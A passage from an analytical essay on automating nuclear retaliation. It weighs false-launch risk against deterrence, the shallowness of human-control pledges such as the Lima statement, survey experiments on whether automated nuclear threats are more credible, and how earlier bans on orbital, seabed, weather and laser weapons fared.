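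Making retaliation more certain can also make an accident more likely. Schelling pictured a driver who threatens to crash the car unless an armed hitchhiker throws his gun out of the window. The driver has to speed up to make the threat believable, and may crash before the hitchhiker has time to obey. Schelling assumed that the risk of such an accident rises with the probability of carrying out the threat, as a dog that reliably bites intruders may also bite more passers-by. If the threatener gains 1 from compliance and loses Y from an accident, the accident risk has to stay below 1/(1 + Y) for the threat to be worth making. The best threat in the model is just strong enough to deter, because a stronger one adds risk without improving deterrence. An automatic launch system is much stronger than it needs to be to deter any enemy who isn't desperate.

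### The break-even error rate

A state deciding whether to automate retaliation has to compare the attacks it might prevent with the wars it might start by mistake. If the yearly chance of an attack is p without automation and q with it, and the yearly chance of a false launch is f, automation lowers the total risk only if f is less than p − q. This assumes that a war does equal harm whether it begins with an enemy attack or a false launch.

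A state with submarines that can survive an attack gives an enemy little reason to target its leaders. Suppose its yearly chance of being attacked is 1 in 10,000, and automatic retaliation would cut that to 0.8 in 10,000. Automation is then worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a false launch is below 1 in 50,000. A state that fears decapitation might face a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack, which automation would cut to 0.2 in 1,000. For that state, automation is worthwhile if the chance of a false launch is below 1 in 1,250, a threshold forty times as high.

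| Assumption | State with survivable submarines | State that fears decapitation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal harm from either route to war | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| A false launch does twice as much harm as an attack | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Automation makes any war that begins with an attack a quarter worse | No error rate is low enough | About 1 in 1,330 |

In the last row, the enemy attacks anyway and the machine sends more missiles in reply. If the extra deaths on both sides make such a war 25% worse, the submarine state gains nothing even from a perfect machine, because 0.8 times 1.25 is 1. A government that ignored deaths in the enemy country would leave this row out.

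Britain and France belong in the first column, and the United States probably does too. Their position is also preferable because, as Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a force that can survive an attack reduces the danger from false alarms. The Soviet Union of the early 1970s fits the second column if Kalashnikov was right that only 2 per cent of its missiles could have been launched after an American attack. North Korea probably fits it today. China could end up in either column, depending on how well its submarines and mobile missiles can hide.

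But a frightened state should compare the machine with its other remedies rather than with doing nothing. If better command posts and pre-delegation would already cut the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 0.3 in 1,000, automation would cut it by only another 0.1 in 1,000. The acceptable risk of a false launch would then fall from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 10,000. This leaves aside any accidents the other remedies might cause.

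If Perimeter's builders were right that it lets a leader ignore a doubtful warning, its net risk is the false launches it causes minus the hasty ones it prevents. This is probably the best argument for the system, but it supports the semi-automatic version almost as well, because the leader only needs to believe that someone will be able to retaliate.

A rival can cancel the benefit by building the same machine. Suppose the frightened state's machine has a false-launch rate of 1 in 2,000 a year, well within its limit. If its enemy copies it, the combined rate is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is more than the 0.8 in 1,000 that the first machine saved. Kahn's objection about a race therefore applies to far more modest devices than his own.

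Nobody can measure these error rates. After fifty years without a failure, engineers could be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly rate was below about 1 in 17. They would need about 3,700 years without a failure to be as confident that it was below 1 in 1,250. It helps to test components separately and require several kinds of sensor to agree, but engineers can't test the machine in the conditions in which it would have to work.

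The chance of an attack is no easier to estimate, and frightened governments may overestimate it. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) studied how two sides' fears might multiply as each worries about what the other fears. A government caught in this could place itself in the second column when it belongs in the first. It would then consider a machine with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 safe, even though the machine would raise its yearly risk of war from 1 in 10,000 to 1.8 in 10,000.

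Even in theory, most of the pledging states give up little by promising not to automate retaliation. A state that is exposed to decapitation and has no good alternative to automation could give up a lot.

### Agreements that ask for little

States mostly keep their international agreements. In the early 1990s, a group of scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes concluded from this that punishment matters much less than people had assumed. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, called the group the managerial school and offered another explanation, that governments mostly choose to sign agreements that require only modest changes.

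They compare this to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Orchestras in her district have cut their rehearsals by 75 per cent and still make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She hasn't considered that the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements make cheating more tempting, so they need heavier punishment. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, a treaty to cut tariffs by 5 per cent survives if each country can punish cheating for two periods. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

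By this measure, the human-control pledges are very shallow for the four states that made them. Britain, France and the United States described their joint promise as consistent with long-standing policy, which comes close to saying that it required no change. Even if all four states keep their pledges for the next twenty years, that record alone won't show that the pledges restrained any of them.

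The managerial school, as Downs and colleagues summarise it, answers that states seldom break agreements out of deliberate defiance. They usually do so because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to comply or circumstances change. The school recommends better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness. It argues that retaliation is expensive and can destroy cooperation that both sides still need. In a later article, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs writes that the school treats formal enforcement provisions as almost irrelevant.

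Both sides could be right about different nuclear states. A state that relies on submarines has little temptation to build an automatic system whatever its rivals do, so there would be few violations to punish. Disputes over unclear wording are more likely, for example if a government buys warning software that others think violates the pledge's wording on "informing", and clear definitions would help prevent them. A state that fears decapitation might think it needs automation to survive, and better definitions would not remove that temptation. Downs and colleagues accept that shallow agreements may do a lot of good, but object to treating them as a model for agreements that require more.

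An agreement's depth can change while its text stays the same. Depth depends on what a state would have done without the agreement, and that may be different in 2040. If an enemy learned to find British submarines, a pledge that had not constrained London for years could suddenly forbid something it wanted to do. None of the texts provides any punishment for breaking the pledge.

### What a pledge tells other governments

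Governments also make promises to show what they intend. An enemy will discount a promise that any government could easily make, so theorists look for signals that a government with other intentions would be reluctant to send. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by ensuring that they will be penalised later, typically at home, if they fail to follow through. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Supporters of automatic retaliation accept a similar trade-off.

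A government spends almost nothing up front when it makes a human-control pledge. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts public policy statements on AI and votes in multilateral bodies as ways of tying hands, so a pledge could qualify, but only if someone would penalise the government for breaking it. A government with a secret dead hand could make the Lima statement as easily as one without, and would face a penalty only if someone found out. The statement therefore gives other governments little information about hidden programmes. They would learn much more from seeing how a rival's launch authority passes from one person to another, but governments would be much less willing to show them that.

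There is some doubt that domestic publics punish inconsistency at all. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) argues that they do so relatively rarely, and usually when they wanted a hard line in the first place. The paper is about threats, but something similar may be true of promises. Voters angry about a broken human-control pledge would probably have been angry about a nuclear dead hand even without the pledge.

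### What a costless pledge could still do

A pledge can rule out a future option even if it forbids nothing the state has built or planned. An option has value even if it is never used, because circumstances change. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance a government will want automatic retaliation within thirty years, and that its pledge would stop it in one such case out of five. The pledge then lowers the chance of a dead hand from 10 per cent to 8, and the government loses nothing if it never wants one. The pledge has this effect only if there is a real chance that the state will change its mind and the pledge makes doing so harder.

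Governments sometimes gain by giving up options. Schelling described American alliances as a process of destroying choices that would look "too attractive in an emergency". He meant the choice to stay out of a war, but a government might also want to stop a frightened successor from connecting the warning system to the missiles. A pledge does little to prevent this if the successor can quickly cancel it. It works better if the armed forces have by then trained officers, written procedures and bought equipment on the assumption that a person will always be needed, although software could make even that quicker to reverse.

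The pledge could also help people inside the government who oppose a reversal, because they can point to it instead of having to win the whole argument against a dead hand again. In the United States, members of Congress can cite section 1638. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists that section and the Lima statement among laws and agreements that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions, but this overstates the force of both. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Guerra (2025) considers writing human oversight into American law essential but not enough.

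This can work only if the opponents learn of the plan in time and have some power over money or appointments. Pre-delegation stayed secret for decades, so they might not learn of the plan. In China they would have no independent legislature or press to appeal to, although an officer could still raise the Lima statement in an internal debate.

Other countries' expectations may matter more there. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired general Jack Shanahan (2025) sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. If governments come to regard human control as normal, a state that abandons it will have to explain why. Rivals who expect each other to keep people in charge also have one less reason to automate their own systems. But they have to believe the promise and be willing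 to let a breach affect something the offender cares about, such as an alliance or a negotiation. Earlier arms bans are a better guide than theory to how often that happens.

The pledge is not legally binding, so one objection is that it rules nothing out. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) pointed out within days of the Lima meeting that the statement bound neither side and might never lead to a formal agreement. A treaty would have the advantage of making a reversal slower and more public, but states can leave treaties too, and a government that believed its survival was at stake would probably do so.

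The harm a state would suffer from reversing its pledge has to be compared with what it would gain. For a state that relies on missile submarines, the gain is so small that even a little embarrassment might outweigh it, though such a state probably wouldn't automate retaliation anyway. A summit statement won't stop a government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders next month. The pledge is most likely to restrain a government near the break-even point, whose advisers disagree about how often the system would fail.

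## Experiments on whether automated nuclear threats work

If Schelling was right that a leader can gain by giving up the option of backing down, people should take an automated nuclear threat more seriously than one a human could still withdraw. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) on two samples of the British public and one of Members of Parliament (MPs). They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not adjust them to fit the answers. If automation does give a state leverage, a state that pledges to keep human control gives up something useful, even if nobody has planned an automated system.

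### A Russian threat over Estonia

The respondents read about a crisis set in 2030. The war in Ukraine is over, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, which Britain must help defend as a fellow NATO member. Putin warns NATO not to fire missiles at his forces or send strike aircraft against them, and says that Russian radars and satellites could detect such an attack. This is the ambiguous threat, because he does not mention nuclear weapons.

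Respondents then read a version in which Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In the human-controlled variant, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated variant, Russian AI would launch as soon as early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft, with a computer making the final decision. In both variants, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and the automated one adds that the system is switched on.

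The researchers measured credibility by asking people for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. They measured effectiveness by asking people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they supported or opposed Britain joining its allies in crossing it. They also asked how likely Russia was to launch by mistake even if NATO held back.

The researchers recruited 800 British citizens through the online platform Prolific for the first survey, in September 2023, and about 1,060 for the second, in February 2024. Each person read only one of the two explicit threats, chosen at random. For the second survey, the researchers cut the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, since a real automated system might include an override. YouGov surveyed 117 MPs using this milder wording in October 2024. Because so few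 MPs were available, each read both explicit threats, in random order.

Public samples are relevant because voters can limit what a democratic government does in a crisis. Sukin and Seitz (2026) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics* that public attitudes affect the credibility of nuclear threats, especially in democracies. *Atomic Responsiveness*, another survey experiment that included sitting British MPs, examines how public opinion can enable and constrain elite preferences on nuclear use.

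### Explicit threats against ambiguous ones

The clearest result is that explicit threats worked better than ambiguous ones, whether or not they were automated. In the first survey, 35 per cent of respondents given the ambiguous threat thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent of those given an explicit threat of either kind. With an explicit threat, support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent, and respondents were also less willing to take military action that Putin had not warned against. The second survey confirmed the advantage of explicit threats.

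MPs moved in the same direction, but not as far. They put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the ambiguous threat. Their estimate was 3.6 percentage points higher after the human-controlled threat and 4.5 points higher after the automated one. Opposition to crossing the line was also higher, by 0.39 and 0.56 points respectively on the seven-point scale. All four differences were statistically significant. These comparisons come from a 2025 draft of the article, and the published version mentions the ambiguous threat only in a footnote.

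The finding is consistent, but the comparison has two problems. The explicit versions added a confirmed military order as well as plainer words, and a real threat might come without such an order. Everyone also read the ambiguous version first, so reading about the crisis a second time could account for part of the change. Among the public, the comparison between automated and human-controlled threats avoids both problems, because participants were randomly assigned to groups and both groups read about a confirmed order.

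### Automated threats against human-controlled ones

The extra effect of automation is smaller and less consistent. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the human-controlled one.

| Measure | Public, 2023 (800) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility: expected chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher (p < 0.001) | Significantly higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
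| Effectiveness: opposition to crossing the line | Significantly higher (p < 0.05) | Higher, but not significant | Significantly higher: support about 9 points lower (p ≈ 0.02) |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Significantly higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

The p-values give the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if automation had no effect.

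The gain in credibility among the public looks solid. The first survey's wording may have inflated it, because telling people that Putin would make the final decision also reminds them that he could change his mind. But the gain remained when the researchers removed that sentence. In an essay for general readers, Schwartz and Horowitz put the gain at over 13 points in a survey of more than 1,000 people, a number of respondents consistent with the second sample. The gain did not depend consistently on how hawkish respondents were or how much they thought they knew about AI, although knowledge of AI did matter in the experiments on automation bias.

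The evidence that the public would back down is weaker. In the first survey, 20 per cent of those facing the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those facing the human-controlled one. But overall support for crossing it was between 42 and 47 per cent in both groups, so automation seems to have made opposition stronger more than it reduced support. In the second survey, the difference in effectiveness between the two threats could have been due to chance.

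MPs showed the opposite pattern. They found the automated threat no more believable, but they were less willing to defy it. Support for defying it fell by nine points, or about ten or eleven people in a sample of 117. This was the only one of three outcomes on which automation had a statistically significant effect. Even if automation affected none of the three, and the outcomes were unrelated, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of at least one p-value of 0.02 or lower.

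The size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. On the full seven-point scale, automation added only 0.18 points to the MPs' opposition, with a p-value of about 0.04 in the 2025 draft. The draft describes its tests as checking whether differences were greater than zero. If that means they were one-sided, a two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Assuming the scale runs from 1 to 7, the MPs' average answer under the automated threat was 3.0, still on the side of defending Estonia with missiles and aircraft.

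The small sample does not easily explain why the survey found no credibility effect among the MPs. The same 117 MPs gave significantly higher estimates, by about four points, when the threat became explicit, so the survey would very likely have detected an increase as large as the public's 12 points. Elites and ordinary citizens usually respond alike in such experiments, according to a review of 162 paired comparisons cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, so the gap here is unusual.

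### Backing down without believing

MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent under both explicit threats. That is surprisingly low for the automated threat, because they had read that a machine would launch if NATO intervened and that intelligence agencies had confirmed it was switched on. Taken at face value, the scenario implies a figure close to 100 per cent. Many MPs must have assumed that Putin could override the machine, that it might not work, or that he was bluffing.

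Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why some MPs nevertheless backed down. The first is uncertainty about the odds. Two MPs might both put the odds at 39 per cent, but one might be fairly sure of the figure while the other could imagine anything from 10 to 80. Nobody can bargain with a computer as they could with Putin, and an MP unsure of the odds might prefer a limited loss in Estonia to the possibility of an unlimited one. The second explanation is political, since it may be easier to tell voters that Britain held back because of an unprecedented machine than because of another threat from Moscow.

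The survey cannot separate these two explanations. Asking MPs for a range instead of a single figure would test the first, and telling some of them that their decision would stay secret would test the second. Both differ somewhat from the tied-hands argument, in which people yield because they have become more certain the threat will be carried out. Even among the public in the first survey, higher credibility accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to cross the line, according to the 2025 draft. Fear of accidents may account for some of the rest.

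### Accidents, and the price of making the threat

The public expected automation to make an accidental launch more likely, but MPs saw little difference, putting the chance at 26.3 per cent with Putin in control and 28.2 per cent with a computer. The milder wording cannot fully explain this, because the second public sample read it too and still saw a greater danger. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith in the testing a state would carry out before switching on such a system. MPs may also have thought the crisis was already so dangerous that automation added little risk.

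These beliefs could affect whether a government adopts automation. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with Americans, attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether people thought them more error-prone than human-operated weapons. A government that wanted an automatic launch system might therefore face resistance from the public, but less from politicians. However, the British MPs were judging a Russian system, and they might demand more of a British one that could start a war in their name.

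Threats also provoke the people who receive them. In the first survey, explicit threats led the public to see Russia as more dangerous. They also made people more willing to increase defence spending "significantly" and less supportive of giving up Britain's nuclear weapons. A country that wins a crisis by making threats could therefore face a better-armed opponent a few years later. The researchers did not ask MPs these questions.

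Automation did not add significantly to any of these three harms. Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted that it would, and they suggest that the human-controlled threat had already shifted answers so far that they had little room to move further. A leader who has decided to threaten nuclear war openly may therefore lose little more goodwill by automating the threat, but one who would otherwise have stayed vague would suffer the full loss that comes with an explicit threat.

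### What the experiments leave open

Survey respondents faced no real danger, so someone who chose to defend Estonia in a survey might choose differently if a nuclear power's forces were on alert. The results could therefore be wrong in either direction. MPs also do not order air strikes, though a prime minister would hesitate to fight a war that most of them opposed.

Because each MP read both explicit threats, some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered to suit them. Others may have repeated their earlier answers to seem consistent, which would hide a real effect. The researchers cite studies that found neither problem was large, and one in which asking the same people repeatedly gave much the same results as using separate groups, but with greater precision. Splitting the 117 MPs into separate groups of about 58 would have made any effect hard to detect.

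The scenario limits the results more than the sample does. Russia is the aggressor, its leader is alive, and the machine responds to a conventional attack on troops abroad. The surveys therefore do not test whether a system like Perimeter would discourage a decapitation strike.

The largest omission is whether people would believe the system was real. Respondents learned from their own intelligence services that it existed and was on. In a real crisis they would have Putin's word and perhaps some disputed intercepts. In their essay, Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that outsiders could hardly verify such a system, and that leaders have a reason to bluff if automation gives them an advantage. If people thought there was a 50% chance that the system was real, and responded in proportion, the public's 12-point gain in credibility would shrink to about six. Schwartz and Horowitz think even a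 doubtful claim could unsettle an opponent, particularly if it came from an autocrat who distrusts his generals or is losing a war, but they did not test this.

No independent replication has come to light. The second public survey comes closest, and it confirmed the effect on credibility but not the effect on willingness to back down. The data are public, so others can check the analysis. Much of the discussion since has come from the researchers themselves, including an interview on a War on the Rocks podcast, *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda, 2026). A more sceptical view, from AI Frontiers, is that researchers are fixated on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic dangers. This is a criticism of the premise more than of the experiments, since an automated threat could work as the surveys suggest even if no leader would make one.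 Schwartz and Horowitz themselves think most leaders are unlikely to make one.

### How much leverage a pledge gives up

The automated threat in these surveys would break the Lima statement because a computer decides whether to use a nuclear weapon, but an explicit threat under human control would not. A state that keeps its pledge can therefore still make explicit threats, and gives up only the added effect of automation. Among MPs, automation accounted for 0.18 of the total 0.56-point shift on the seven-point scale, or about a third. Counting only whether MPs supported crossing the line, it accounted for about 9 of 13 percentage points, or roughly two-thirds, though even this effect left most MPs' positions unchanged.

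The threatener has to weigh this advantage against what happens when the threat fails. Suppose NATO has a 60 per cent chance of intervening and crossing Putin's line if he keeps control of the decision, and that automation cuts this by nine points, to 51 per cent. The 60 per cent is invented, and assuming that NATO's behaviour would shift as much as MPs' opinions did is generous to automation. If Putin would carry out the threat 39 per cent of the time, as the MPs guessed, the chance of nuclear use is about 23 per cent under human control. With a machine that works as announced, it is 51 per cent, because the machine launches whenever NATO intervenes. Even without counting accidents, Russia would have more than doubled the risk of nuclear use to reduce the chance of NATO intervening by nine points.

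A leader could try to get the leverage of an automated threat without the risk by claiming to have automated the launch decision while secretly keeping it under human control. But the more attractive this bluff is, the less reason anyone has to believe it. A state that has pledged to keep human control would also have to announce that it had broken its pledge.

The surveys measured how British people respond to a Russian threat, not how Russian or Chinese leaders would respond to a British, French or American one. The results therefore apply most directly to Russia, which said in 2026, after all three surveys, that human involvement and judgement remain decisive in its nuclear affairs. Putin's threat in the scenario would be hard to reconcile with that statement. China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first already rules out a threat of this kind. The United States and France might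 want a more believable way to protect their allies, but the experiments did not test a threat made in an ally's defence.

The results mainly give Britain a reason to want other countries to make the same promise. Schwartz and Horowitz favour a legally binding ban on automated launch, also written into each country's domestic law. They accept that verification might be impossible, but argue that a formal commitment would increase the consequences of breaking the promise. Such a ban would require Russia to give up an advantage that swayed about ten of the 117 MPs. Britain would also lose the option of automated launch, but nobody has shown that it could use that option to its advantage.

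## Earlier bans on weapons that few states planned to build

Governments have previously banned weapons they did not want. Downs and colleagues would expect states to keep such bans as long as they do not want the weapons. A better test comes if a government decides years later that it wants the weapon. Four agreements are old enough for this test: the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit; the 1971 Seabed Treaty; the 1977 convention on changing the environment as a method of war; and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The relevant facts for each are what states had planned when they signed, what the ban stopped, and what happened once a government wanted the weapon.

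### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit began as a non-binding promise, like the human-control pledges. In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defence secretary, said that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. He also thought doing so would be irrational for either side, according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Claims No Interest in Orbiting Thermonuclear Weapons*.

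Declassified records mostly support him. The United States gave up an option that some officers had wanted to keep, but no programme. On 8 October 1963 senior officials met to prepare a position for talks with Moscow. General Hamlett, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that they had wished to keep the right to put small nuclear weapons in orbit, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting suggests that the Pentagon had anti-satellite weapons in mind. But Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, said that nobody had a clear idea why the option was needed. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, insisted that the promise would have to cover all nuclear weapons, and Hamlett agreed.

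President Kennedy preferred a UN resolution to a formal agreement because it would avoid problems with Congress. The General Assembly adopted one on 17 October 1963, and its main commitment later became Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

A secret government study from about the same time suggests why the step from resolution to treaty may have mattered. In the Office of the Historian's *Planning Implications for National Security of Outer Space in the 1970s*, officials recommended keeping weapons of mass destruction out of orbit while the Soviet Union did the same. But they thought that if the United States ever developed an orbital weapon that would radically improve its position, it should consider deploying it "so long as there were no binding international agreement prohibiting it". Because the study was secret, they were not writing to impress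 a foreign audience. By their reasoning, a statement like the one Biden and Xi made in Lima would still have allowed the United States to consider deployment, whereas a treaty would have ruled it out.

The Soviet Union had more at stake. The CIA's *Soviet "Orbital Rockets"* (1965) reports that Nikita Khrushchev hinted in 1961 that it could put weapons in orbit, and claimed in March 1962 to have a "global rocket". Missilery.info's *R-36 strategic missile system with 8K69 orbital missile* dates the conceptual design of such a missile to December 1962. FAS dates the missile's first flight test to December 1965, more than a year before the treaty opened for signature.

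American officials called the weapon a fractional orbital bombardment system. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls back. The Soviet weapon put its warhead into orbit about 100 miles up, and a braking rocket brought it down, usually before it had circled the Earth once. The low path could avoid some American warning radars, and nobody could work out the target until about three minutes before impact. In the LBJ Library's *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967), McNamara guessed that the Soviets wanted to catch American bombers on the ground. The United States had rejected the same weapon some years earlier, mainly because it was less accurate than an ordinary missile and carried a smaller warhead.

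### A convenient reading

The treaty allows nuclear missiles to pass through space on their way to a target, as the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* explains. When a reporter asked McNamara whether the Soviet weapon broke the treaty, he replied that the Soviets had agreed only to keep warheads out of "full orbit", a phrase that does not appear in Article IV.

Edward Welsh, who ran the White House's space council, objected the next day. He wrote that a spacecraft is in orbit once it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if somebody brings it down sooner. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff preferred to argue that nothing suggested the test missiles had carried nuclear warheads. He added that the Soviet missile could clearly make several orbits, and that he did not think the government had worked out what to do if one did so and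 nobody could tell what was on board.

The first time a party to the treaty wanted something close to the banned weapon, its main rival, the United States, read the treaty generously enough to allow it. In a cable filed with the LBJ Library's *Further Thoughts on FOBS*, the State Department told embassies that even a test with a live warhead would be legal if the warhead did not complete an orbit, and that the treaty would not stop the United States from building the same weapon. The treaty had been in force for only a month, and Keeny drafted a statement for a senator warning that accusations nobody could prove would weaken it.

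The Soviet Union put a regiment with 18 launchers for fractional orbital missiles on alert in August 1969 and retired the missiles in January 1983. It never put a nuclear warhead in orbit. FAS attributes the retirement to the SALT II agreement of 1979, which banned these missiles by name, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. The University of Maryland Digital Archive instead says that American infrared satellites could by then detect the launch, which had reduced the element of surprise. Both may be right. The United States never ratified SALT II, so a specific ban that was not in force may have achieved more than a general ban that was, although the weapon had lost much of its value by 1983.

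The 1967 interpretation has lasted. The State Department later accused Russia of violating a treaty on intermediate-range missiles with its new weapons, but did not allege a breach of the Outer Space Treaty. The Space Review suggests that the 1967 precedent may partly explain why.

### The satellite in storage

A clearer test may be under way now. In February 2024 John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said that Russia was developing a space-based anti-satellite system that would violate the treaty. The Space Review notes that he would not say whether the system was a nuclear weapon or only ran on nuclear power. The head of U.S. Space Command has since said that Russia was thinking about putting a nuclear anti-satellite weapon in orbit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia planning to put nuclear weapons in space, US general warns* (2026). *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon,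 US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) states that the Defense Intelligence Agency reported in November that Russia was developing one.

On 23 November three German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, before the end of the year. Cook (2026) reports in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* that German officials would not confirm this and that the Russian embassy called it propaganda. Podvig, whose work on Soviet launch procedures is among the most careful, told Cole (2026), in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, that he did not think there was evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit.

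Russia would have a motive to use a nuclear weapon in low orbit, where one explosion could disable thousands of satellites. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) argues that Soviet and Russian planners have long treated destroying American satellites as part of their nuclear war plan.

If the reports are right, the treaty did not stop Russia from designing and assembling the weapon, and it probably never forbade either step. Russia reportedly finished the satellite several years ago and has kept it near Moscow (Cotterell, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*). The treaty may be one reason Russia has not launched it. A launch would also anger China, whose satellites would be at risk too. Another possible reason is that the technology is not ready. The Jerusalem Post reported that Cosmos 2553, a satellite that American officials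 connect with the programme, appeared to be tumbling out of control.

The ban has at least affected how Russia argues its case, since it has answered each accusation by declaring its loyalty to the treaty. Yet in April 2024 it vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban, arguing that the text should have covered every weapon in space. If Russia did launch the satellite, it could keep denying that there was a warhead inside.

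### The seabed

The Seabed Treaty comes closest to a ban that required no sacrifice, at least from the United States. In May 1968 General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, listed several weapons that the Pentagon was considering for the ocean floor. The Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals* (1968) mentions "Turtle", which would crawl along the bottom or sit on it, and "Rocksite", a set of tunnels for missiles. None was in the five-year development programme. By June the Pentagon had agreed, in a memorandum enclosed with *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze)* (Nitze, 1968), that the proposed treaty would prohibit nothing in its "current or projected" plans.

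The Joint Chiefs still opposed the treaty. They told the defence secretary in April 1969 that the main consideration had to be the risk to possible future programmes, not current ones. Ware (1969) forwarded their paper, among others, in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*. Their position was reasonable, since the United States had better access to the deep oceans than the Soviet Union and would have gained more from putting missiles there. They also objected to the inspections the Soviets had offered, because the United States had more equipment on the seabed than anyone else and the military did not want Soviet inspectors looking at it. Keeny and Halperin, in *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin*, told Henry Kissinger that the Joint Chiefs' own staff expected to lose the argument.

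They did lose it, and the treaty opened for signature in February 1971. President Nixon had said that such an agreement would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", as quoted in Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*. No government is publicly known to have tried to put nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, but there was little reason to try, because a submarine can hide by moving and the Pentagon expected most fixed systems to cost more than submarines or missiles on land.

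The treaty has therefore hardly been tested. Russia's Poseidon torpedo could conceivably test it if Russia left one waiting on the seabed. American officials discussed a similar problem in 1968, when Rusk thought a submarine with a fixed anchor "would be in trouble" under the American proposal, but one anchored for navigation would not.

### Weather as a weapon

The convention on environmental modification differs because one of its sponsors had already used the method in war. The secret study of space policy had mentioned weather manipulation as a conceivable weapon for the 1970s, although its drafters could not name a technique. Soon afterwards, in Operation Popeye (1967 to 1972), American aircraft seeded clouds over enemy supply routes in South-East Asia. Military intelligence estimated that this had increased rainfall by up to 30 per cent. According to Medic in the Green Time's *Operation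 Popeye* (2015), an unofficial history, scientists called the figure a guess because nobody could separate the extra rain from that of an ordinary monsoon.

According to Weather Modification History's *The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) Weather Warfare Ban*, the United States renounced the hostile use of climate modification in July 1972, even if someone later showed that it could work. The convention followed public exposure of Operation Popeye and pressure from Congress. American and Soviet negotiators submitted identical drafts in August 1975, and the convention now has 78 parties, according to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. When it opened for signature in May 1977, the United States had not used cloud seeding in war for almost five years and had never shown that it was effective.

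The convention covers only techniques that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" and damage another party. Peaceful weather modification is legal, so states can keep the capability. Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war* describes China's cloud-seeding operation as the largest in the world.

The Carnegie Council's *Environmental War* accuses Saddam Hussein of environmental warfare in the 1990s, when his government drained the land of the Marsh Arabs in southern Iraq. The draining is the nearest thing to a later violation, but the treaty did not cover it because Iraq was not a party and the victims were its own citizens. No party is known to have wanted a weather weapon badly enough to risk violating the ban, perhaps because no one can yet direct a storm at an enemy.

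### Lasers that blind

Blinding lasers were a real loss to the states that gave them up. The Royal Navy sent lasers to the Falklands in 1982 to dazzle Argentine pilots but did not use them, according to a letter from the defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, to Margaret Thatcher, released three decades later. By 1995 the U.S. Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, the Laser Countermeasure System, that could disable enemy sights and damage the eyes of anyone looking through them. A Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser, the ZM-87, for use against soldiers' eyes.

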